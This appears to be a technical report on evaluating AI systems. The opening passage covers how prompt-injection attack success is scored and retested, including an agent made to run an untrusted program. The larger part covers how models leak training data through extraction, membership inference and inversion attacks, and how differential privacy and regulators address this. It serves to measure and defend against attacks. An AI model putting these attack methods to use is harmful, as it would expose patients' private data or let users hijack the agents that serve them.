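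The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on the scoring rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts counting an attack as successful if at least one attempt works with requiring every attempt to work. If the kettle attack works 28% of the time and the testers make five independent attempts, the probability of success is 81% under the first rule and 0.2% under the second. The retailer should use the first rule, because a dishonest customer needs only one successful attempt to get a refund. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports both a 100% attack success rate on Gray Swan's platform and one violation in every 25 conversations. Both figures can be true if the 100% is the share of agents that failed at least once.

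The measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of prompt injection across many models, the rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the attacks and 15.4% with a simpler automatic check. For refunds, the testers can avoid most of this uncertainty by checking whether the payment service sent any money.

The report should also give results separately for each harmful outcome. OWASP advises against dismissing a severe outcome just because it rarely occurred in testing.

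### When results expire

A test result applies only to the version that the testers attacked. Against the same automated attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 3% of scenarios and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 31%. The update helped in this case, but the older model's result would have been a poor guide to the newer model. If the retailer spreads 300 failed attempts evenly over three versions, only 100 apply to the current one, and the bound rises from 1% to 3%. Some suppliers also update a model without changing its name, so the retailer should ask for a fixed version or notice of changes.

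Rerunning only the saved attacks can make an updated model look more secure than it is. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but it was less resistant to new attacks that CAISI and its partner wrote for it.

New tools can make a test result obsolete even if the model stays the same. CAISI gave its agent access to a command line and found that attackers could often make it download and run an untrusted program, an attack that AgentDojo's original tests did not include. If the retailer lets its assistant change delivery addresses, the 300 refund attempts don't show whether an attacker could redirect somebody's parcel.

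A test result can also go out of date when the retailer's system hasn't changed. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the weaker attackers but failed against the stronger one, although the model was the same. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes prompt injection as a continuing threat rather than something a company can fix once. The retailer therefore needs to retest on scheduled dates as well as after listed changes. Rerunning the saved attacks may be enough after an instruction is reworded, but a new model or payment tool requires new attacks by people who know how the system has changed.

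## How models give away training data, and how leakage is measured and reduced

The retailer's testers tested whether a dishonest customer could get a refund. Checking whether a model leaks its training data takes different tests. The hospital needs these more than the retailer does because it fine-tuned its model on patients' notes.

### Memorisation and the attacks that exploit it

Suppose a user types the opening line of a patient's admission note and the hospital's model completes the note word for word. The model had already memorised the note before anybody typed that line.

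In an extraction attack, an attacker gets a model to reproduce text from its training data. Published books are useful for testing this because anyone can compare the output with the original. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 openly available models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Commercial services add safeguards against such output, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how long passages were extracted from four of these services.

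Membership inference shows only whether a particular record was in the training data, but that can reveal a person's diagnosis if, for example, the model was trained only on patients with a rare disease.

Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from a model's responses. For example, an attacker might adjust a random image step by step until a face-recognition model confidently labels it with one employee's name. The result may be a rough likeness of that employee, but it may also be a typical image for the category that matches no single training photo.

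A model can guess a patient's condition correctly without having memorised the patient's record. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on coded hospital records, such as diagnoses and lab results. When one patient's prompt included a very low count of one type of immune cell, the model predicted HIV in over 30% of its continuations. Such low counts are common in people with HIV, so a good doctor might have suspected the same. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. The researchers flagged that case for further tests because the prompt gave no clear sign of the condition. But falls are more common among heavy drinkers, so this prediction may not come from memorisation either. To find out, a tester would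 need to know what the model would have predicted if the patient's record had not been in the training data.

### What makes a model memorise

Language models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times. This is a particular problem with medical notes, because doctors often copy text from one note into the next. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, looked at the passages their model had memorised that were both medically revealing and specific to one patient. Of these, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

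Training a model on the same dataset several times has a similar effect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained one small model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so that both processed the same amount of text. Membership inference reached an AUROC of 0.620 on the first model and 0.744 on the second, where guessing scores 0.5. For a somewhat larger model, AUROC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Developers often make several passes over a small fine-tuning set because one may teach the model too little.

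The effect of a model's size on its vulnerability depends on how much data it is trained on. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable when the dataset stayed fixed, but not when it grew in proportion to the model. In the second case, a model with about a billion weights (AUROC 0.553) was less vulnerable than one with 85 million (0.699). The hospital trains a large model on a small archive, which puts it in the worse position.

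Rare strings are riskier than common ones. A model can learn to write "no known drug allergies" from thousands of notes about other people, but it can get a patient's phone number right only by memorising it or by luck. Hayes and colleagues found that the passages most exposed to membership inference tended to be longer and to contain more unusual words. Passages used late in training also tended to be more exposed.

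### Testing with planted strings

The hospital doesn't know in advance which notes its model will memorise, but it can plant strings of text, called canaries, in the training data and check whether the model reproduces them.

A tester might invent 2,000 sentences of the form "The patient's locker number is 583 204 917", each with a different random number. She adds 1,000 of them, chosen at random, to the training data and keeps the rest out. After training, she calculates the probability the model assigns to each number. If the model has memorised nothing, the planted numbers should score no higher than the others, because the two groups differ only by random selection. Without memorisation, the chance that a particular planted number scores higher than all 1,000 that she kept out is one in 1,001. She can also plant some sentences once and others ten times to measure the effect of repetition.

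The advantage of this method is that the tester knows exactly what went into the training data. If the test misses even the planted strings, its failure to find real records is only weak evidence that the model doesn't leak them. But Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that the method assumes the real records most at risk behave like the planted ones. It also has to start before training, so the hospital can use it on its own fine-tuning but not on the model it got from the technology company.

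### Comparing members with non-members

The other common test uses real records. One of the strongest versions, the likelihood ratio attack, works as follows.

1. The tester gathers records that were in the training data (members) and similar records that were not (non-members).
2. She trains a number of reference models, each on a random half of all these records, so that about half the reference models have seen any given record.
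3. For each record, she measures how well the reference models predict it, keeping those that saw it separate from those that did not.
4. She measures how well the hospital's model predicts the same record and calculates which of the two groups it resembles more.
5. She flags the record as a member if the resemblance to the first group exceeds a threshold, which she sets so that she wrongly flags very few non-members.
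6. She reports the true-positive rate, the share of members she flagged, alongside the false-positive rate, the share of non-members she flagged.

The reference models correct for some notes being easy for any model to predict. A note recording a routine blood-pressure check, for example, will score well whether or not the model was trained on it.

Training reference models takes a lot of computation. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000, with up to a billion weights each, and used 128 for each attack. When they trained the target models in the usual way, with one pass over a suitable amount of data, the attack's AUROC stayed below 0.7. Attacks that need less computation often do little better than guessing on large language models. With too few reference models, a tester can badly underestimate leakage. In an experiment on images by Brännvall and colleagues, an attack identified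 12.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate with 64 reference models, and as few as 2.7% with eight.

A poor choice of non-members can also invalidate the test. Some earlier researchers used text from after a model's training cut-off as non-members and reported AUROC values of about 0.8. Hayes and colleagues consider those results invalid because the attack may have been detecting the text's age rather than whether the model had trained on it. The hospital would make the same mistake if it compared training notes from 2024 with new ones from 2026. It should instead set aside a random sample of notes before training and use those as non-members.

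### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose two attackers each examine 1,000 patients whose records were in a model's training data and 1,000 whose records were not. The first attacker is right 55% of the time, and is equally unsure about every patient. The second identifies 40 of the patients in the training data with certainty and guesses the rest at random, so she is right about 51% of the time. The second attack is more serious despite its lower average accuracy, because it exposes 40 people. The first attacker learns almost nothing about anyone, since there is a 45% chance that he is wrong when he says a patient was in the training data.

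The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate shows this difference. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the second attack identifies at least 4% of members, while the first might identify 0.2%. A low false-positive rate also matters because most of the people an attacker checks will not be in the training data. If he checks 100,000 people and 1,000 are members, even a 0.1% false-positive rate produces about 99 false alarms.

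An average over all records can still hide the people at greatest risk. Brännvall and colleagues cite a case in which Aerni and other researchers identified 4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. Such a record could belong to a patient with a very unusual history. Brännvall and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for the most vulnerable records separately.

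A test that finds nothing should also come with a statement of the smallest leak it could reliably detect. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 training notes at a 0.1% false-positive rate. One false alarm is likely even if the model leaks nothing, and Brännvall and colleagues calculate that the tester would need at least four flagged notes to rule out chance. If the attack catches every leaking note, about seven would have to leak for the tester to have a 95% chance of getting four flags. If it catches only one in ten, nearly 70 would have to leak. Dozens of patients could therefore be exposed even when the test detects no leakage, which matters if the hospital wants to claim in law that its model is anonymous.

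### What an appointment reminder can reveal

The study by Ronaghi and colleagues comes closest to the hospital's situation. They further trained a language model with nine billion weights, in three passes, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. The notes still contained names. They then gave the model varying amounts of information about a patient and asked it to write a note.

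When the prompt contained only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children, the model copied little (4.8% of the average generated note) and predicted sensitive diagnoses at close to chance. The model leaked far more when the prompt gave the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, which could all appear on an appointment reminder. Of the notes generated from these details, 95.9% contained a run of at least 30 tokens from the patient's own records. Those notes drew on an average of 2.81 different records, even though the prompt described only one visit. Among generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis in question, the AUROC for recovering it was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

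To check that this information came from the training data, the team chose 400 patients for each diagnosis, half of whom had been in the training data. About half the patients in each of these two groups had the diagnosis, and the groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes. With the appointment details, the average AUROC was 0.223 higher for patients whose notes had been in the training data. With only the publicly known facts, there was no difference, so any correct predictions there came from general patterns.

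The results probably overstate the danger in some ways. About 36% of the copied tokens came from standard phrases such as "Negative for chest pain", which reveal little. The team chose patients with sensitive diagnoses and left their names in. When the model attributed HIV or an abortion to a patient, it was right at least 98% of the time, but about half the patients in the test had the diagnosis. An attacker who tried ordinary patients would probably get more false attributions. The team tested the model before the further training that turns a text generator into an assistant, which could make leaks more or less likely.

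Other tests have found much less leakage. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025) describes limited but measurable leakage from a model that answers questions about patients' records. Hayes and colleagues picked the 1,000 passages that their attack most confidently classed as members of one small model's training data. The attack was right about 713, but none of those could realistically be extracted, because an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting even the easiest one. Membership inference and extraction seem to measure different things, so the hospital should test for both.

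### Testing military models for inversion

An enemy who captures a drone also captures the model inside it, and may try to work out what the model's developers trained it to recognise. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, built a test for this with funding from the US Military Academy. Their software runs an inversion attack on an image classifier to produce reconstructed images for each category, then uses models that handle both images and text to describe them. It combines four scores, all expressed as percentages:

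- quality loss, how often a separately trained classifier puts a reconstruction in the right category;
- feature loss, how often written descriptions of the reconstructions point to the right category;
- label loss, how often an image-and-text model matches the reconstructions themselves to the right label;
- model stealing loss, how well a copy of the model, trained with help from the reconstructions, performs on the original training data.

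The rating depends on the average of the four, which counts as low risk below 55% and high risk above 65%. In one experiment on a public set of everyday images, three common model designs scored about 69%, 64% and 56%, so the design affected the score. Making 100 reconstructions per category instead of ten made no difference to the scores.

The team then tested a classifier for five categories of military vehicle, including tanks and air defence systems. It scored 41%, or 46% after they tuned the attack and the scoring models on the classifier's own training data to simulate a worst case. Both scores count as low risk, but they are hard to interpret. Quality loss was 100% in the first test, partly because the software only saved reconstructions that the target model had classified correctly. The other three scores in that test averaged about 21%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing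 among five categories.

The low scores may also reflect a poor measure of leakage. The model used to compute the label score recognised only 11% of real photographs of military vehicles before tuning and 36% afterwards, so it could hardly have recognised blurry reconstructions. Shumaker and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to the target model, which classified only 70% of test images correctly; a more accurate model might have leaked more.

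### Collecting less, redaction and deduplication

The surest protection is to leave sensitive data out of training. To learn to write discharge summaries, the hospital's model needs notes from hospital stays, but it may not need a patient's psychiatric history from ten years earlier. Staff could also remove each note's header, which contains the name, date and doctor, because most of the leakage in Ronaghi and colleagues' tests came from appointment details, which appear at the top of a note. The study did not test this change, and leaving out too much could make the model worse at summarising complicated cases.

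Redaction removes identifying details from the notes that remain. Software can find most names and phone numbers, but if the hospital's 50,000 notes contain ten names each and the software catches 99% of the names, 5,000 will be left. Ronaghi and colleagues also warn that redaction works less well for some demographic groups than for others, and that a person's job, family and medical history can identify them without a name. For instance, a note that describes a patient as the only female firefighter in a small town would identify her.

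Deduplication reduces the repetition that makes memorisation more likely. The hospital can use the same software that finds copied text in a search for poisoned documents, but it has to look for repeated passages within notes as well as repeated notes. If a paragraph about a patient's miscarriage appears in twelve of her notes, the hospital can delete eleven of the copies. It should also check whether deduplication has protected patients. In Ronaghi and colleagues' study, 45% of the memorised passages appeared in the notes of several patients, and much of this was boilerplate. Removing boilerplate would improve a model's score on a test for copied text without protecting anyone. Deduplication also misses a fact that twelve doctors have each expressed in their own words.

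### How differential privacy limits what one record can reveal

These measures reduce the risk by an unknown amount. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on it. Let *D* be a training dataset and *D′* the same dataset with one record removed or added. *M* is the training procedure, which involves some random choices, so that running it twice on the same data can produce different models. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results and every such pair of datasets,

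P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Including one record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The limit may fail completely with probability up to δ, so developers set δ very low.

#### Clipping and noise

For each example in ordinary training, a program calculates a gradient, which is a list of changes to the weights that would help the model predict that example better. It then averages the gradients in a batch and adjusts the weights accordingly. An unusual example can produce a very large gradient and noticeably change the weights.

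Private training changes this in two ways. The program clips each gradient *g*, shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit *C*, and then adds random noise to the sum. For a batch of *B* examples, the average becomes

(1/*B*) × (Σ *g* · min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖) + noise)

where the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of σ × *C*. If *C* is 1 and a note about a rare disease has a gradient of length 8, the program divides the gradient by 8. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether the note was in the batch at all. Because the noise does not grow with the batch, it does less damage to the average when the batch is large. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the training steps to get ε.

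#### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, and an attacker wants to know whether a certain record was in the training data. Let *S* be the set of models that would lead him to say yes. If the record was in the data, the probability that he says yes is his true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is his false-positive rate. The definition therefore gives

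true-positive rate ≤ e² × false-positive rate ≈ 7.39 × 0.1% ≈ 0.74%

An attacker who wrongly flags no more than one non-member in 1,000 can correctly flag at most about seven members in 1,000. This limit holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. For ε = 1, the limit would be 2.7 in 1,000. Once ε exceeds about 6.9, the attacker could in principle flag nearly every member at the same false-positive rate.

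#### One sequence or one person

The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. If a fact appears in several records, the limits multiply, because removing the fact means removing all of those records. The following table assumes ε = 2 for each text sequence and that δ remains negligible. The last column shows how sure an attacker can become that the fact was in the training data if he started out 1% sure.

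| Sequences containing the fact | Effective ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest confidence after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74% | 7% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | almost 100% | 97% |

If four of a patient's notes mention her HIV status, a privacy guarantee that covers each note separately provides almost no assurance about that fact. The model may not leak it, but the guarantee no longer rules out a leak. The hospital could instead treat all of a patient's notes as one record and clip their combined gradient. This limits her total influence on the model, but it usually requires more noise or leaves the model less to learn from. Her brother's notes might also mention her illness, and this limit would not cover them.

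#### Judging a vendor's claim

NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that its software prevents anyone from being re-identified from a database. To help organisations assess such claims, NIST published SP 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). According to Brännvall and colleagues, the guidelines cite research describing an ε of 0.1 as strong protection and values below 1 as reasonable. Many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, and values near the top of that range do not always provide meaningful protection. A buyer should therefore ask for ε, δ, the unit the guarantee covers and the exact variant of differential privacy. The buyer should also ask whether the vendor has used the same data for anything else, because the privacy losses add up.

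The guarantee also depends on correct software, and an audit with planted strings can expose mistakes. If a vendor claims ε = 2 but a tester reliably identifies 3% of planted strings at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the true ε must be at least ln(30), or about 3.4, so the code or the calculation is wrong. An audit that finds no such contradiction does not prove the guarantee.

#### What it costs

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, is one of the best public examples of what differentially private training requires. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The model has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences, and the noise on each weight had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping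 limit. The hospital's 50,000 notes would fill less than a tenth of such a batch, so the hospital would have to accept relatively more noise or a larger ε.

The developers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, exact or approximate, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested showed some. This test detects only copied text, not facts that the model learned from several sequences. Some documents also appeared up to seven times in the training mixture, and the guarantee applies to each copy as a separate record.

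VaultGemma answers fewer questions correctly than Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 and 6% for GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019. On a set of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 52%, Gemma 3 scored 71% and GPT-2 scored 51%. Google's researchers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Private training may not account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older training methods of Gemma 2.

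An option that takes less computation is to start with an ordinary model trained on public data and apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) suggests that the choice of public data matters. It describes a way to choose the mixture of public data for a model with 355 million weights, which the researchers then fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. They protected each user rather than each email. At ε = 1, the better mixture reduced perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, by about 13% compared with an equal mixture. The researchers left out received and forwarded messages because an email with several authors is hard to assign to one person. Medical notes that describe a patient's relatives are hard to assign for a similar reason.

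This kind of fine-tuning would protect the hospital's patients but not the people in the original model's training data. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

### Output filters

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. The hospital could block any answer that contains a long run of words from the training notes, or a name or date of birth that does not belong to the clinician's current patient. Such a filter costs little, can be added to a model that is already trained, and would stop the most obvious leaks.

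An output filter can miss a diagnosis that the model expresses in new words or implies by listing the patient's medication. If the filter blocks only text that matches the training notes, an attacker can submit a sentence about a patient and ask the model to repeat it. A refusal suggests that the sentence is in the patient's records. An attacker who steals the model's weights can also run the model without the filter.

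Restricting the form or number of answers helps too, but Brännvall and colleagues note that membership inference can succeed even when a model returns only a label. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. One company reported campaigns to copy its models that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges in total.

### Removing data after training

Suppose a patient asks the hospital to delete her records a year after the model went into use. Erasing the files doesn't change the model. Researchers use the term "unlearning" for removing a record's influence from a trained model.

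The exact method is to retrain the model without her notes. This takes less computation if the hospital has divided the notes among several smaller models and combines their answers, because it then only has to retrain the one trained on hers. According to Brännvall and colleagues, dividing the notes this way reduces accuracy on complex tasks. If the supplier's original model also contains information about her, retraining on the hospital's notes won't remove it.

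Approximate methods only adjust the existing weights, so the hospital needs to test whether they worked. A membership inference test has little statistical power for a single person. Hayes and other researchers found that the usual tests overestimate the protection, because an attacker who tailors the attack to each record does considerably better.

Removing some people's records can also expose others. Brännvall and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the 10% of records most vulnerable to membership inference and trained new models from scratch. Some records that had been safe then became vulnerable. One explanation is that unusual records are vulnerable, and removing the most unusual ones makes others stand out. With two recent approximate removal methods, leakage increased for more than half of the remaining records.

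None of these methods changes copies of the weights that other people already have. If the hospital has given its model to three partner clinics, it can ask them to replace their copies, but it cannot recall a model it has published.

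## Rules for models trained on health, genomic and other personal data

Data protection authorities in the European Union, Finland's health data authority and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) differ on whether a model trained on patients' notes may leave a protected computer system when the notes themselves may not. The weights contain no readable notes, and a clinic that received them could write better discharge summaries without seeing another hospital's files. But the model may have memorised some of those files, and nobody can recall the weights once other people have copied them.

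Suppose five hospitals pool 250,000 notes so that a university team can fine-tune a language model to write discharge summaries. The team wants to give the model to small clinics that can't train their own. The hospitals keep the notes in a secure research environment, where approved people can analyse sensitive data and staff check everything that leaves. British guidance calls this a trusted research environment, and EU law calls it a secure processing environment.

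### From project approval to the exit

The team first needs permission to use the notes. In Finland it would apply to Findata, which can grant permits for projects that combine registers from several organisations, according to Suomi.fi's *Data permit for secondary use social and health register data*. The application is also the best time to decide who will receive the model. Brännvall and colleagues warn that if an organisation waits until a model is ready to be transferred before asking whether it is anonymous, it may find out too late that the model is not.

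The team also has to bring the technology company's original model into the environment. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* describes how one British environment handles this. Staff check incoming files for malware, and if the model's training data was sensitive, they also want evidence that this data is allowed in the environment.

During training, the environment logs the team's work, limits the computing power it can use and blocks unapproved data imports. The team can fine-tune the model and measure its accuracy, but cannot email the weights out of the environment.

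Exit checks were designed for tables and charts. Statistics Finland's *Output checking process in FIONA*, for example, asks researchers to export only a few files that they mean to publish. Staff either check these files by hand or sample them at random. A checker can see that a table cell describes only two patients, but can't tell whether a model's weights describe anyone by reading all eight billion of them.

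The check can end in release, restricted access or refusal. Under restricted access, named clinics might receive the weights and agree to controls on their use, or the weights might stay inside while clinics submit notes and receive summaries. If the staff refuse, the team can retrain the model with more protection and apply again.

### The British origins of exit checks for models

Brännvall and colleagues report that researchers who interviewed staff at twenty secure research environments found no guidelines or mature tools for assessing trained models. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021), an early paper on the problem, described three ways the law might treat an exported model. The model could count as anonymous, as possibly containing personal data and so needing safeguards, or as risky enough to need a contract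 assigning responsibility for it.

The GRAIMATTER project then wrote practical advice, published as DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). DARE UK is a publicly funded programme for research on sensitive data. The recommendations cover the period before a project, the work inside the environment, and the model's release. GRAIMATTER advises the environment's staff to withhold some data from the researchers, then use it in simulated attacks on the finished model. The attacks include membership inference and attribute inference, an attempt to work out an unknown fact about a person. The project also advises staff not to rely on average results alone.

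GRAIMATTER also suggested simpler checks. One is whether the model contains training records, as models do when they classify a new patient by finding the most similar stored patients. Such models are generally unsuitable for release. Another check compares file sizes, because a model file should be far smaller than its training data. This works for many conventional models. However, a language model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while 250,000 notes of 4,000 characters take up about one gigabyte. The size check doesn't prove that such a model has stored any notes, but it can't rule it out, because the model is large enough to hold every note several times.

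Training settings also do not reliably show whether a model is safe. In GRAIMATTER's experiments, many settings that appeared safe on one dataset were highly unsafe on others, so the project called for staff to attack each model. Later software, SACRO-ML, automates much of this by warning researchers about risky settings before training and running attacks afterwards. The paper describing it does not report how uncertain the attack results are.

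### The European approach: anonymous to whom?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data, so if the hospitals' model is anonymous, they can share it without meeting the law's requirements for personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's data protection authorities, addressed AI models in a 2024 opinion. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that a model designed to produce information about people in its training data contains personal data. Other models can be anonymous if it is very unlikely that anybody could identify those people from the weights or extract their data through queries.

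Hamburg's data protection authority took a different view in 2024, arguing that large language models do not store personal data, so a patient's rights could cover the training data and the model's answers but not the weights. Some lawyers argue that the model itself is personal data if somebody can extract a patient's details from it by realistic means. Under the EDPB's approach, the answer depends on how likely such extraction is, which testing can help to estimate.

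The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out the assessment in more detail but are not final. The board adopted them for public consultation on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026), the consultation was open until 30 October and final adoption should follow. In November, Brännvall and colleagues were still using the consultation version.

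#### One file, different recipients

Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. If a clinic uses the model for its own purposes, the hospitals assess what that clinic could find out. If a company runs the model on the hospitals' behalf, the hospitals assess what they themselves could find out, given that they have the original notes.

A clinic near the five hospitals probably treats some of the same patients, so it knows their names, birth dates and appointment dates. Ronaghi and colleagues used such details to extract patients' notes from the model they tested. The weights might therefore be personal data for that clinic but anonymous for one 500 kilometres away.

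The hospitals must consider any means of identification that a recipient is reasonably likely to use, including hiring an expert. They can usually assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence that a particular prohibition does not work. A contract that forbids attacks on the model does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical safeguards. The EDPB also cautions against assuming that a recipient has no motive to identify people, because motives change and people can be identified by accident. If a clinic is likely to pass the weights to somebody who could identify patients, the weights may be personal data for the clinic as well.

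Suppose the hospitals removed enough detail for the notes to be anonymous for the university team. Brännvall and colleagues argue on technical grounds that, under strict conditions, the model is then anonymous too. A model computed from the notes cannot contain more information about the patients than the notes do, so a recipient who has no knowledge or means that the team lacks cannot use the model to identify anyone the team could not. The argument fails for a clinic that knows some of the patients, and usually for published weights. It also fails if the technology company's original model had memorised personal data. Brännvall and colleagues leave open whether the law would accept the argument even where its conditions hold.

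#### The three criteria

Under the draft, data counts as anonymous if nobody could isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person from it. Data that fails any of these three tests needs further analysis, because it may still not identify anybody.

Inference matters most for trained models. The draft describes comparing data produced with a person's records to data produced without them. The hospitals would compare the model with one trained without a certain patient's notes. If both models infer diabetes from her medication, the inference comes from general medical knowledge, but if only the original model reveals her miscarriage, that information comes from her notes.

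Training a separate model for every patient would be too expensive, so a membership inference test on notes set aside before training is a practical approximation. The hospitals have to run it while they still have the notes. Once an organisation deletes its original data, nobody can repeat the comparison, and the draft then points to a rebuttable presumption that an inference does not rely on the person's data. This could reward an organisation for deleting the evidence early, although the draft also says it should document its testing.

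The hospitals can assess each recipient separately or use a simplified approach, which ignores differences between recipients and assumes that somebody will be able to use any realistic means of identification. The simplified approach suits published weights, which anybody can download. With either approach, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant for every patient, and the hospitals should reassess it as attacks improve.

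### Findata's questionnaire

*Secondary Use of Health Data* (2024) describes how researchers in Finland work in secure environments such as Findata's Kapseli. According to Brännvall and colleagues, a permit holder who wants to export a model fills in a 28-question form about the model, its training data, performance and intended use, and any techniques that protect privacy. The form includes a question on whether anybody has tested the model's resistance to attacks. Findata then assesses whether the model is anonymous, using a risk-based approach.

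The main advantage is that an authority outside the research team makes the decision. The form also takes little effort to complete, whereas a strong membership inference test may require dozens of reference models. For a simple formula that predicts readmission from six measurements across several thousand patients, answers about the model's design may be enough.

Comparing a model's performance on training notes and new notes gives weaker evidence about leakage for a language model. A large gap would be evidence of leakage, but the gap is only an average, so even when it is small the model could still recite a few patients' notes.

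The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, requires national health data access bodies to review download requests so that users can take only non-personal data out of the environments it covers. It does not specify how a reviewer should decide whether a model's weights are non-personal.

### NIH's rule for genomic data

NIH funds medical research and gives approved researchers access to genomic data from volunteers. In 2025 it issued a notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*. As issued, the notice let approved researchers train generative models on controlled-access genomic data, but they could not share the models beyond the approved users or keep them after the project closed.

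Genomic data calls for particular caution because people cannot change their genomes, and a person's genome also reveals information about their relatives. In 2008, Homer and other researchers showed that someone who already had a person's genetic profile could detect that person's DNA in a mixture from many people, and that the same method could work on published summary statistics, even when no individual records were released.

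NIH's approach is easier to apply than the European one because nobody has to prove that a particular model is anonymous. It also avoids the risk that a model will be released just because a weak attack on it failed. But it treats a model that has memorised hundreds of genomes much like one that has memorised none. The notice concerns generative models, so it does not address classifiers trained on the same data, which may also be vulnerable to membership inference.

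| | Who decides | Evidence | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB draft guidelines | The organisation responsible for the data, which must be able to justify its decision to the authorities | The three criteria, with documented tests | They can leave as anonymous data if recipients cannot realistically identify anybody; otherwise the GDPR applies |
| Findata | Findata | A 28-question form, which may report attack tests | They can leave if Findata accepts that they are anonymous |
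| NIH notice of 2025 | NIH sets the terms when it grants access | The type of model and the data used to train it | They stay with approved users, who may not keep them after the project |

### Testing the tests

If the university team's attack on its own model fails, that could mean either that the model is safe or that the attack was weak. Under the draft European guidelines, organisations should document their testing, but, as Brännvall and colleagues complain, the guidelines lack instructions for designing a test, reporting its uncertainty or showing that the method works. They also do not specify whether to assess a model's weights or its answers, and they omit secure research environments and differential privacy.

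Other regulated fields require more evidence that a test works. For example, EU rules on drug residues in farm animals allow a screening method only if it wrongly clears samples in no more than 5% of cases. Brännvall and colleagues want similar evidence for re-identification tests.

#### How validation would work

Under their proposal, testers would first try the method on reference cases where they know what has leaked. The tool Anonymeter shows how this can work for synthetic data (artificial data meant to resemble real records). Its developers copied a known share of real records into the synthetic data and checked whether the reported risk rose with that share. It mostly did, but one of the three attacks gave misleading results on two of the datasets. The developers could detect this only because they knew how many records they had copied.

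Testers would use these trials to establish how small a leak the method can reliably find, whether it tends to over- or underestimate leakage, and how uncertain its results are. The validation would cover only the kind of release and attacker tested, so a test validated on small image classifiers might not be valid for the hospitals' language model.

For each release, an assessor would examine the model's documentation and decide how much testing it needs. If the testing requires an attack, she would fix the method and the pass mark in advance, so that nobody could try several attacks and report only the most reassuring result. Her report would state the uncertainty in the results, the results for the most exposed patients, and the events that should trigger a new assessment. She should be independent of the people who want to release the model.

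The uncertainty can change whether the hospitals release the model. Suppose a test of 1,000 training notes is expected to flag one by chance, and it flags exactly one. The best estimate is that nothing leaked, but the 95% upper bound is 0.37% of the notes, or nearly four, even if the attack catches every leaking note. Under a cautious rule, the hospitals would compare 0.37%, rather than zero, with their limit. They would sometimes hold back a safe model, but would be less likely to release a leaky one.

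#### What remains untested

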